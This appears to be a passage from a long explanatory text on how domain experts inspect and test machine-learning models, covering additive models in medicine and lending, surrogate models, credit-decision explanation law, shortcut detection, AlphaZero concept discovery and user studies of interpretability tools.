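Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. A model that used this pattern to send asthma patients home would have put them in danger. The neural networks had almost certainly learned the pattern too. The project's researchers knew several ways to correct it, but they chose logistic regression because they could not tell what else the networks had learned.

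Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 14,199 patients from the same project. It had 46 inputs and added terms for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma curve showed the same protective effect that the earlier project had found. The curves also showed lower predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the earlier project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more intensive care.

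A test set would not have exposed the asthma problem, because the asthma patients in it had received the same care, so predicting a low risk for them was accurate. Finding the problem took someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma. A credit model could have a similar problem. If a lender approved people with poor repayment records only when a manager found strong reasons to trust them, those borrowers might repay unusually well, and a model trained on the approved loans could learn that a poor record lowers the risk.

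Curves can also reveal problems in the records. The heart rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, the range that includes most healthy people. Caruana and colleagues found no recorded values in that range. For 91% of patients the value was 0, apparently because staff had not measured the heart rate or had considered it normal. A credit officer might find that some applicants with a recorded income of 0 were unemployed and others had left the box empty.

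### Redrawing a curve

Because each curve acts separately, an expert can change one without retraining the model. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, an on-screen tool for this. The user selects part of a curve and flattens it, smooths it, or makes it only rise or only fall. After each change, the tool recalculates accuracy and shows which kinds of people the change affects. It also keeps a history of edits so that others can review or undo them.

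Wang and colleagues used the tool with a doctor on the pneumonia model. They removed the effect of asthma. The curve for age dropped so sharply after 100 that the oldest patients had about the same predicted risk as people 30 years younger, so they raised the end of the curve to the level for slightly younger patients. This change affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in a sample and added two mistakes, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004. The tool also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women, who tend to live longer.

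Accuracy on past cases is a poor measure of such edits, because the editor deliberately departs from the patterns in those cases. The small drop in accuracy shows that the edit did little harm by that measure. Whether people over 100 really are at lower risk is a medical question, and Wang and colleagues say that answering it would require further causal studies.

In lending, experts may disagree about what the curve should look like. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists, four of whom worked in finance, to try the tool on a model trained on loans from LendingClub, an online lender. The model predicted whether applicants would repay. Its curve for the debt-to-income ratio rose between 0% and 3%, stayed level, and then fell between 8% and 40%. So the model rated people with no debt as slightly less likely to repay than people with a little debt.

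Five of the seven thought this made sense, because people with no debt may have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised the low end anyway. One wanted the curve to run in a single direction and expected other inputs, such as the number of open accounts, to account for inexperience. The other did not want the model to penalise people for having no debt. A third left the rise in place but smoothed small bumps, and a fourth would not change the curve without asking finance experts.

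These participants largely agreed about the pattern but disagreed about what a lender should do with it. This is partly a policy question, which a framework can settle in advance by stating which inputs should push risk in only one direction. One participant worried about the freedom the tool gives: "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want." The edit history helps with this only if someone else reads it.

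### Small trees and rules that imitate the model

If a lender already uses a model that is not additive, or rents one from a supplier, an analyst can train a surrogate, which is a simple model that imitates the original's outputs. The analyst runs a set of applicants through the original model and trains a small decision tree to predict its outputs, ignoring whether the applicants repaid. The analyst then runs both models on new applicants. The share of cases in which their outputs match is one measure of the surrogate's fidelity.

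The surrogate's rules depend on the columns it receives. For the invented model, a tree with a debt-to-income column reaches 100% fidelity with a single test, whether the ratio is above 0.5. A tree with separate columns for income and debt has to approximate a slanting boundary with steps, such as "debt above 20 and income below 60". It can come close with enough steps, but the officer would find the rule harder to recognise.

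High fidelity can hide serious errors. Suppose a surrogate agrees with a credit model on 95% of 10,000 applicants. The 500 disagreements could all be among 1,000 self-employed applicants. The surrogate would then be wrong about half of that group, and an officer who read its rules would misunderstand how the model treats them. Similarly, if the model refuses only 5% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everybody agrees with it 95% of the time without explaining any refusals. An officer should therefore ask for fidelity separately for approvals and refusals, and for each group that matters to the lender.

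The surrogate may also give the same answers as the original model while relying on different features. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example from criminal justice. COMPAS is a commercial model that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated its scores with a simple model that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race in the data. In lending, a surrogate might rely on postcode where the original uses income. An officer could check by changing only the postcode on some applications and seeing whether the original model's output changes.

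### The argument for replacing the black box

Rudin uses such cases to argue that lenders, courts and hospitals should stop explaining black-box models and use interpretable ones for important decisions. An explanation that matched the original model in every case would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong for one case in ten, a user looking at a particular case can't tell whether the explanation is right for that case.

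Rudin also argues that simple, interpretable models usually perform about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful columns and have been carefully prepared. Interpretable models can even lead to better results, because they help people notice and correct mistakes in the data. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, while correcting the data brought significant improvements. Rudin also reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If people mistype 1% of these entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

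Evidence from lending is less favourable to simple models. In the tests by FinRegLab and Stanford described below, complex models generally predicted better than simpler ones and produced smaller differences between groups. However, the simple baseline was logistic regression, and an additive model with flexible curves can predict better than that. On Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia data, such a model beat both logistic regression and a random forest. A lender considering Rudin's advice should therefore compare its black box with a good additive model on its own loans, not only with logistic regression.

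Another difficulty is that a model can be too large to check in full. Caruana and colleagues also trained an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It was about as accurate as the best black-box model they tried (an AUC of 0.7833 against 0.7835), but it had more than 4,000 terms. An expert can check why it gave one patient a high score by looking at the few largest terms for that patient, but nobody is going to examine them all. Photos are difficult for a different reason, which is that individual pixels have no meaning. Rudin argues that some interpretability is possible with photos without losing accuracy, but the concept bottleneck models that De Santis and colleagues built were still less accurate than the original networks.

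Rudin's objection also applies less to some uses of these views than to others. It is serious if a lender gives an applicant a surrogate's rule as the reason for a refusal. But if an officer uses the rule only to choose test cases for the original model, a wrong rule does little harm beyond wasting time. Partial dependence curves are averages of the model's real outputs, not imitations of the model, and Rudin suggests calling such things "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. They can still mislead, as the example of the three applicants showed.

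The practical obstacle is commercial. Rudin acknowledges that a company that charges for each prediction could lose its business if customers could write the model on a card, and sees policy as the only way around this. A bank that buys its scores from a supplier can ask for an interpretable model, but it can't turn the supplier's model into one.

### Explanation tools on real lending tasks

FinRegLab, an American research organisation, worked with Stanford's business school to test whether explanation tools help lenders meet their legal duties. FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) lists seven companies that supplied tools: Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The researchers also tested open-source tools, including SHAP and LIME.

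*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022) covers the study's work on fair lending. The researchers built two baseline credit models, one using logistic regression and the other XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees. Some of the companies built their own models. Each company named the ten inputs that contributed most to differences between a legally protected group and other applicants. Four of the seven companies then recommended ways to make the models fairer without losing too much accuracy, and the researchers added their own method.

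The researchers measured accuracy by AUC and fairness in two ways. The adverse impact ratio divides the approval rate of the protected group by that of the comparison group, so approval rates of 40% and 50% give a ratio of 0.8. The standardised mean difference compares the groups' average scores relative to how widely scores vary. They repeated the tests on a second set of applicants with a different make-up.

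Two of the responses recommended dropping the inputs most responsible for the difference between groups. This significantly reduced accuracy without significantly improving fairness. Automated methods did much better. One trained the model both to be accurate and to keep the difference between groups small, and varied the balance between these aims to produce a range of models. Another tried many combinations of inputs and settings without using information about group membership, leaving a compliance team to compare the results. The improvements carried over to the second set of applicants. No single tool was always best, because the ranking depended on the credit model and the measure of fairness.

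The failure probably occurred because the remaining inputs carried much of the same information. A model without the postcode column can partly reconstruct it from income, rent and type of employment. Deleting a column may therefore not help, even if an officer is right that it drives a difference. Blattner and colleagues attribute the failure to using the information mechanically. The study tested the tools' output and the companies' recommendations, so it does not show what credit officers would have done with the same lists. The workshop paper reports the direction of these results but not their size.

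Blattner and colleagues add that reasonable descriptions of the same model may disagree. If two tools rank the inputs differently, the officer should change the disputed inputs on real applications and record the new scores to see which ones affect the score, rather than simply choosing the more plausible list.

### What a refused applicant is entitled to know

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives applicants in the European Union a right to an explanation of an automated decision. *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) summarises the court's ruling of February 27, 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

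The court ruled that whoever is responsible for the assessment must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule.

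The court's suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation, which works like a counterfactual image except that the program changes columns instead of pixels. In the invented example, B earns 40,000 and owes 30,000. If the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 0.10, B could have got the loan with a debt of 20,000 or less, or with an income of 60,000 or more. Both statements are accurate, so someone has to choose which to give. B can use either to check whether the lender had the right figures, or to plan a new application.

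Some counterfactuals are accurate but useless to the applicant. An applicant can't act on "You would have got the loan if you were ten years younger", although a credit officer or a regulator would want to know it. Changing the inputs may also improve the score without making the applicant any more likely to repay.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that turns someone down to send an adverse-action notice, which must either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. With an additive model, the lender can read the reasons straight from the curves. The applicant whose debt added 0.8 and whose missed payment added 0.5 would see debt listed first and the missed payment second. For a black-box model, the lender has to estimate each input's contribution with a tool such as SHAP, and another tool might produce a different order.

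The duty to give reasons also affects how lenders build models. Two of the data scientists in the study by Wang and colleagues said they had to remove counterintuitive patterns because of adverse-action notices. One explained that applicants phone and expect an immediate explanation. At that company, a legal compliance team inspected the model's behaviour and decided which inputs it could use. This review is an expert check in everyday use, although it is partly meant to make refusals easier to explain.

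### Checking the whole model

The EU's AI Act will add duties for companies that build and use credit models. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported in July that the amendment was in force. The rules were delayed partly because European standards bodies had missed their deadlines for the technical standards that companies are supposed to follow. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies published a quality management standard that month and were still working on the others. The delay does not affect the right in the Austrian case, which comes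 from the GDPR.

Lenders also have a financial reason to examine a model before relying on it. In model-risk management, people who did not build a model review its design, test it, record its limits and monitor its performance in use. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* notes that financial institutions generally have strong safeguards for developing and validating models. Reviewers can readily include the comparison with the credit framework in this work.

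FinRegLab distinguishes between what drives predictions for one applicant, for a group of applicants and across the whole model, and each calls for different visualisations.

| Question | Who needs the answer | Useful views |
|---|---|---|
| What led to this refusal? | The applicant, and staff who answer complaints | Counterfactuals; ranked reasons |
| Why does one group get worse scores? | Compliance staff and regulators | Curves for each group; comparison with fairer alternative models |
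| What has the model learned about risk? | Credit officers and independent reviewers | Individual and average curves; surrogate rules with fidelity by group |

Explanations for applicants cannot replace an expert's review of the model, even if every explanation is accurate. Suppose a credit model had learned that a poor repayment record lowers risk, just as the pneumonia models learned that asthma does. The applicants this favours would get their loans, and lenders do not send reasons to approved applicants. Refused applicants would receive accurate reasons unrelated to the fault. An officer who looked at the model's curve for repayment history could see the fault before the lender approved any loans.

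## How does an expert turn a picture or curve into a test?

When a face appeared in the prototype for "academic gown", Tagade and Rumbelow collected new photos and counted the classifier's mistakes. The medical panels, by contrast, could only offer hypotheses about many of the attributes they saw. An expert who wants to get from a view to a count can follow five steps:

1. Before seeing the view, the expert writes down what should and should not affect the model's answer.
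2. The expert inspects the view and compares it with this list.
3. The expert states a suspicion that could prove false.
4. The team tests the suspicion on new or altered cases.
5. The team changes the data, the model or its permitted use, and tests again.

An expert needs to word a suspicion precisely enough to know which cases to collect and what result would prove it wrong. "The model flags undamaged cars more often in a workshop than on the street" is precise enough, but "The model pays attention to the background" is too vague to test, because almost any result would fit it.

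### Why the expectations come first

For a car-damage classifier, an assessor's list might look like this.

| Feature of the photo | Expected effect on the damage score |
|---|---|
| Hollow, crease or cracked lamp | Raises it |
| Reflection, mud or raindrops | None |
| Workshop, street or car park | None |
| Rust | Depends on whether the policy covers it |

People can find a reason for almost anything once they have seen it. If a heatmap highlights a muddy wheel arch, an assessor may decide that the highlight makes sense because mud often hides dents. Data scientists in the study by Wang and colleagues may have done the same when they explained an odd bend in a lending curve, since nobody had asked them beforehand what shape they expected. If experts list the features they expect before they see the picture or curve, they can tell which features they predicted and which they justified afterwards.

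The list also makes it easier to notice what is missing. If an assessor listed "crease" but sees none in 50 high-scoring photos, they have a reason to collect photos of creased doors.

It also helps to limit how many suspicions the team tests. If a team tests 20 features that have no effect, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 64%. A team that tries many features should confirm anything it finds on fresh photos. The expert may still change the list after seeing the view, but should keep the original so that a reviewer can see what changed.

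### Two hundred cars in two places

In an invented case, the photos that score highest for damage show smooth grey floors, ramps and tool trolleys. The assessor has listed location as something that should have no effect. But garages take many of the photos of damaged cars, so the model could easily have learned otherwise. The assessor suspects that a workshop background alone can make the model report damage.

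The team finds 200 undamaged cars and photographs each one twice, once in a workshop and once on the street. The model flags 48 of the cars in the workshop (24%) and 12 on the street (6%).

The team photographs the same cars in workshops and on streets, so each car's age, paint and overlooked dents are the same in both photos and cannot explain the gap in flags. If the team had compared 200 cars in workshops with 200 different cars on streets, the workshop cars might have been older or dirtier, or had more small dents that the team overlooked, and any of these could have produced more flags. The team also has to keep the camera, distance and angle the same, and should vary which location comes first in case the cars get dirty in between.

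Chance is not a plausible explanation either. The model must have changed its answer for between 36 and 60 cars. If location made no difference, about half of these changes should go each way. The z-score is 36 divided by the square root of the number of changes, so it lies between 4.6 and 6.

Before taking the photos, the team should decide what result would let it drop the suspicion, for example a gap of less than 5 percentage points. If the model flagged 14 cars in the workshop and 12 on the street, with six flagged only in the workshop and four only on the street, the gap would be 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 4 points. The whole interval is below 5 points, so the team could reasonably drop the suspicion. If the model flagged 48 cars in both places, the background would probably not be the cause, but the model would still be flagging a quarter of undamaged cars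 for some other reason.

The actual result shows that the workshop setting matters, but not which part of it. The model could be responding to the floor, the ramps or the reflections of strip lights in the paint. To find out, the team could photograph the same cars again with a cloth over the floor, or with the lights off and the doors open. It should also photograph damaged cars in both places. If the model uses workshops as evidence of damage, it may miss dents on the street, which could cost the insurer more than the false alarms.

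The team can then try three kinds of remedy. It could add photos of undamaged cars in workshops and damaged cars on streets to the training data. It could change the model so that it first removes the background from each photo, although reflections on the car would remain. Or it could restrict the model's use, for instance by sending all workshop photos to an assessor. After changing the data or the model, the team needs a new set of cars to test the result, since a remedy tuned on the first 200 might work only for those cars. The team should check that the gap has closed and that the model still finds real damage.

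### A shortcut in network traffic

Network engineers use classifiers to work out which application, such as Skype or Spotify, sent a packet of data. In *Beyond Measurement Metrics*, Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for checking these classifiers with network experts. It builds on the researchers' earlier interviews and studies with such experts.

Every packet in the study carries port numbers, which the computers at each end use to match it to a program. In a widely used data set, an average of 87% of an application's combinations of source port, destination port and protocol were unique to it. A classifier could therefore do well by memorising these combinations, which may change on another network.

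Cherepanov and colleagues tested whether a neural network relied on packets' ports and the numbers that keep packets in order. The network reached 93.6% accuracy when they hid the packets' internet addresses during training. When they also hid the ports and ordering numbers, its accuracy fell to 50.2%. A simpler model that saw only the ports and one of the ordering numbers reached 93.3%.

The drop may exaggerate how much the network needs these fields, because it was trained only on packets that included them. The researchers therefore retrained it with the fields hidden, and it reached 91.1%, so the rest of the packet contains nearly enough information for the task. An expert would still have to inspect the retrained network, because it may rely on another shortcut.

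The framework organises such work into three loops. In the exploration loop, analysts look for odd patterns in single packets and whole classes. In the verification loop, they check whether a pattern recurs with other explanation methods, data sets and models, and a network expert judges whether it makes sense. In the knowledge loop, the team records what it has learned for future projects. For example, if technical checks showed that a classifier recognised Spotify by its destination port, a network expert might conclude that the link was an accident of the data. The team could then hide the port from the classifier and retrain it.

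Machine-learning specialists can establish that the classifier depends on the port, while network experts know whether it should. Experts can also predict that properly encrypted data should be of little use to the classifier, because it should look like random noise. Attribution maps matched this prediction, as only the first few bytes of the encrypted part mattered consistently.

The framework also requires all packets from one communication session to stay in the same portion of the data, since a classifier could otherwise be tested on near-copies of its training packets. An insurer should likewise keep all photos of one car together, or the test may include cars from the training data.

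Cherepanov and colleagues acknowledge that the framework takes extra time, computing power and expertise. They report no trial in which experts used the whole framework, so its benefit over ordinary testing is unknown.

### What people do after looking

Many visual tools help with only part of this procedure. *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 184 papers from the IEEE VIS visualisation conference between 2016 and 2025 and recorded whether each described someone acting on what the tool showed.

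| What the paper reports | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| An action taken in the tool | 60.3% |
| An action taken elsewhere, such as in program code | 12.5% |
| Only an action that someone might take | 12.0% |
| No action | 15.2% |

More than a quarter of the papers report no changes made as a result of looking at the visualisations. Among the tools for developing models, the most common action was to adjust training settings (39 cases), followed by changing the input features (28), selecting samples (25) and editing data (20). In the workshop case, an assessor could help most with selecting samples and editing data, while an engineer would handle the training settings. Developers were the main users of the earlier tools, but tools for people who use finished models have become more common since 2021.

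Xing and colleagues recommend that every explanation come with a suggested action, such as removing a feature linked to a cluster of errors. Such suggestions could encourage people to skip the test, and removing suspect inputs did more harm than good in the lending study by Blattner and colleagues. A button that collects matching cases for a test would often be safer than one that deletes a feature. Xing and colleagues also found that only about 15 papers had tools that let users save, restore or manage versions of a model, which a team needs to compare results before and after a change.

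They also recommend showing people the model's prediction while they label data, but acknowledge that this may bias the labels. An expert checking a model can avoid this bias by recording a judgement before seeing the prediction.

The survey claims "unequivocal evidence" for the merits of visual tools. Counting reported actions cannot establish that the tools help, because a person may look at a chart, change a setting and make the model worse. The survey shows what people did with the tools, but not how often their suspicions were right.

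### When the model knows something the expert does not

An expert's list can also be wrong or incomplete. Chess is useful for studying this because programs now play far better than any person. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that researchers could still predict many human chess concepts accurately from its activations.

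In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not have. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with weaker lines it had considered. For each comparison, they searched for a direction in the network's activations that was stronger along the preferred line. Positions in which the same direction separated good lines from weaker ones became examples of the concept.

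Most of these directions were of little use for teaching, so the researchers applied two filters. First, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the later version in a concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second filter kept only concepts that AlphaZero's own games accounted for better than human games did, which removed 27.1% of the remainder. Together, the filters kept less than 1.8% of the concepts.

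Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in a three-stage experiment. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They never saw a name or description of a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
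|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but with this mix of results the standard error across the 13 concepts cannot be below about 0.32. The gain would still be unlikely to arise by chance, but the larger error makes the evidence weaker.

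It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and note that seeing AlphaZero's lines may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. When they taught earlier versions of AlphaZero, random positions from AlphaZero's games helped less than the concept's own positions. The grandmaster study had no such comparison, so a second group who studied random AlphaZero lines would have shown how much of the gain came from the concepts.

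In one puzzle, an unfamiliar idea can look like a mistake because it seems to waste a move. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere to attack, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed, so White can sacrifice the queen, the most valuable piece, for a lasting advantage. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved. Comparing the two positions is a small counterfactual test, because they differ only in where that pawn stands.

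*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found signs of a similar gap in another model that plays at grandmaster level. The model's early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which drive its stronger play, accuracy was 50% to 65%.

A feature missing from the expert's list is therefore a reason to investigate, not necessarily an error. Cherepanov and colleagues propose that a finding needs support from both technical evidence and expert interpretation. A team that applied this rule too quickly might have rejected the bishop's detour, which goes against how people learn to play. In chess, players can continue the game to find out whether the model or the expert is right. Other fields need an outcome that does not depend on the model or on the expert's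 first impression.

Suppose a damage classifier responds to a slightly uneven gap between the bonnet and the wing, which the assessor had not listed. The team could choose cars with no visible damage, some with uneven gaps and some without, and have a mechanic who doesn't know the model's scores measure their frames. If bent frames were more common among the cars with uneven gaps, the assessor would have learned a new sign of damage from the model. The team should use cars from several garages, because a feature that predicts damage at only one of them may be a shortcut. A credit officer would find this kind of test harder to run, because a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Even if postcode predicts repayment, a lender may decide not to use it.

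### Testing without knowing the mechanism

The workshop test required neither knowledge of the network's internal mechanism nor access to its weights. The team predicted that the model would flag more cars in one place than in the other, then counted the flagged cars. The result would stand even if the high-scoring photos that prompted the suspicion had been unrepresentative. Rudin's objection to simplified explanations does not apply to the count, because it comes from the model itself.

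The grandmasters also learned from positions and moves alone, but Schut and colleagues had used the network's activations to choose those positions. People may be able to learn or check a concept without looking inside the model, but still need someone else to look inside to find it.

The main difficulty is that models can give similar answers for different reasons. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) studied six image networks that predicted how authentic people would find AI-generated pictures. They left each pretrained network unchanged and trained a small added final part ten times. The average correlation between predictions and human ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.63 across the networks.

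Grad-CAM maps from different training runs of the same network were similar, with average correlations between 0.78 and 0.99, but maps from different networks agreed much less. When Re Depaolini and Hasson instead masked small patches of each picture and recorded how the prediction changed, the maps from different networks had an average correlation close to zero, except for VGG16 and VGG19, which are closely related. They conclude that a model's success at predicting human judgements is weak evidence that its explanations show how people make those judgements.

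The disagreement between the maps matters less for someone checking a particular model, because each map could be right about its own network. But it means an insurer cannot assume that a heatmap of last year's classifier applies to this year's, even if the two classifiers are equally accurate. Part of the disagreement may come from the methods that produced the maps, since the researchers did not formally check how reliable the maps were on each network.

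Their clearest example of a model that was right for the wrong reason came from using only the networks' predictions and people's ratings. People tend to rate high-quality pictures as more authentic, so a network could predict authenticity by estimating quality. When the researchers removed the part of the ratings and predictions that quality could account for, the remaining correlation was only 0.01 and 0.03 for the two VGG networks, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 for the others. This worked because the researchers had thought of quality as a possible shortcut and had ratings for it.

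Behavioural tests cannot cover every case. Two damage classifiers might both flag 48 cars in the workshop and 12 on the street, one responding to the workshop floor and the other to reflections from strip lights. The test would not distinguish them, but they could give different answers in a workshop lit by daylight. If photos vary in 20 yes-or-no ways, such as wet or dry and day or night, there are more than a million combinations. Rare faults are also easy to miss. If a model makes no mistakes on 200 random photos, its true error rate could still be about 1.5%, or 1,500 mistakes in 100,000 claims.

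### Questions that need a look inside

A team can use behavioural tests to find out whether a workshop background changes the model's answers, how often, and whether retraining has helped. Some other questions require access to the network's activations or weights.

An expert may also want to test whether a model contains information that it does not use. A lender, for example, might want to know whether a credit model has reconstructed applicants' ethnicity from other inputs, even if changing those inputs has so far not affected its scores. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the chess study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues noted that a network may represent a concept that does not affect its output. They tested for this by strengthening the concept's direction inside the network and checking whether the output changed. *How Machine Learning Models Encode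 Knowledge* (Schut, 2025) treats this check as a separate stage, carried out after a researcher has located the concept.

Internal analysis is also needed to find out whether two models that pass the same tests use the same computation. This matters to an insurer that uses a second classifier to check the first, because classifiers that work the same way are likely to fail on the same photos.

Searching a model's units can also suggest faults that nobody thought to test for, such as the palm-tree units that Dreyer and colleagues found contributing to the class "ox". The search may not find every fault, and what a unit appears to represent still has to be tested.

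To repair a network by changing only part of it, the team also has to know which part to change. It still has to test the repair on new cases, because switching off the units that seem responsible may not be enough, as Dreyer and colleagues found with their melanoma network.

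## Do people find more model errors with these views?

In our invented example, high-scoring photos led an assessor to suspect that workshop backgrounds caused false alarms. To find out whether a view of a model helps real people make such discoveries, researchers need an experiment in which the right answer is already known and only some participants see the view. They have mainly used three measures, and people can score well on each without understanding the model.

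| Measure | What participants do | How to score well without insight |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Predict the model's output for new inputs | Assume the model is always right |
| Planted flaw | Judge models, some of which have a fault that the researchers put there | Reject every model |
| Decisions | Do a task, such as a diagnosis, with the model's help | Copy a good model |

A study that asks people to predict a model's answers should report separately how well they predict its mistakes. Suppose a classifier labels photos "damage" or "no damage" and gets 90 of 100 right. An assessor who always expects it to be right predicts 90 of its answers correctly. A colleague who foresees eight of the ten mistakes, but also expects eight that don't happen, predicts 90 correctly too, although only the colleague has learned anything about where the model fails.

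The decision measure is closest to everyday work, but it doesn't test how well people check a model. A doctor who uses a model's advice may diagnose more patients correctly without ever noticing that the model relies on rulers or skin colour.

Many studies also ask participants how confident or satisfied they are, but a clear picture can raise these ratings whether or not the model is sound. If a heatmap highlights a dented door, an assessor may feel more confident in the label "dent" even though the model is responding to a reflection in the same place.

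### Generated pictures and real photos

In the first careful comparison, real photos helped people predict a model's responses better than generated pictures did. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked ten people to predict which of two new photos would strongly activate a channel in Inception-V1. Participants first saw nine images that activated the channel strongly and nine that activated it least. They chose correctly 82% of the time when these images were generated by the 2017 Fourier method and 92% of the time when they were real photos. Without any examples, they did little better than guessing.

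Participants made more than twice as many mistakes with generated pictures as with real photos. When they answered correctly, they took 3.7 seconds longer on average and were less confident. The generated pictures still helped them considerably, but their opinions of these pictures varied widely and were neutral on average. Asking people whether the pictures made sense would therefore have been a poor way to judge how useful the pictures were.

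A second experiment, with 23 people, compared newcomers with people who knew image networks or feature visualisation. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that an assessor would not need machine-learning training to use such examples. The number and choice of examples mattered more. With one high-activation example, participants were right 73% of the time if it was a real photo and 64% if it was a generated picture. With nine high-activation and nine low-activation examples, the figures were 91% and 72%. An assessor should therefore see low-activation photos beside the high-activation ones.

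Borowski and colleagues tested people only on photos with extreme activations, so the results give little evidence about photos with middling ones. The test photos were real, like those a claims assessor deals with, so any advantage this gave to real examples is relevant to the assessor's work.

Generated pictures are supposed to isolate what activates a unit. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, 2021) tested this by covering part of an image, such as a dog's head, and asking online workers and experts how the activation would change. Accuracy was 68% with generated pictures and 60% with no pictures. Generated pictures had no substantial advantage over simpler kinds of example.

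*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports a large experiment on nine networks, using the two most common ways of illustrating a unit. People did not understand units any better in networks that were larger or trained on more data, and the newest networks seemed harder to interpret than older ones.

These results come from tests of single units or channels, using the visualisation methods and networks of the time and none of the newer generators. Someone can predict which photo will activate a channel without knowing whether that channel makes the classifier mistake a reflection for a dent.

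### Predicting what a self-driving car will do

A safety driver, who sits behind the wheel of a self-driving car during tests, has to predict what the whole system will do and take over before it makes a mistake. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) tested whether named concepts help with this prediction. Several of the researchers worked at Motional, which developed the car.

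The car's planner is a neural network that scores several possible paths by how closely each resembles human driving, then picks the highest-scoring one. The researchers replaced its last layer with CW-Net, short for concept-wrapper network. CW-Net first scores concepts such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle", then scores the paths using only those concept scores, which makes it a kind of concept bottleneck model. In simulation, the modified planner's driving differed from the original's by less than 1% on every measure.

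An experienced safety driver then tried the car on a closed course and a private lot, with the concept probabilities shown on a screen. The car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. But the probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" rose just before each stop, although no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place.

The most serious fault was hidden because the car always stopped for a cyclist. The driver noticed that the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1% and began engaging the self-driving mode at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit this one. A separate rule-based safety system had stopped the car each time. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*,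 a driver who knows this can slow down or take control sooner.

Such discoveries of real faults are rare in this literature, but these came from one driver and three situations. Tomov (2026), a Motional engineer, adds in an account of the project, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, that the team used an earlier experimental planner with notable gaps. A view is more likely to reveal faults in such a planner than in a polished one.

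The concept labels were also often wrong. On average, only 23% of CW-Net's concept detections on test data were correct, though it found 77% of the real cases. A false detection can still explain the car's behaviour, as it did when CW-Net detected a stopped vehicle that wasn't there. But leakage is possible, as in other concept bottlenecks, and the driver would not see it on the screen.

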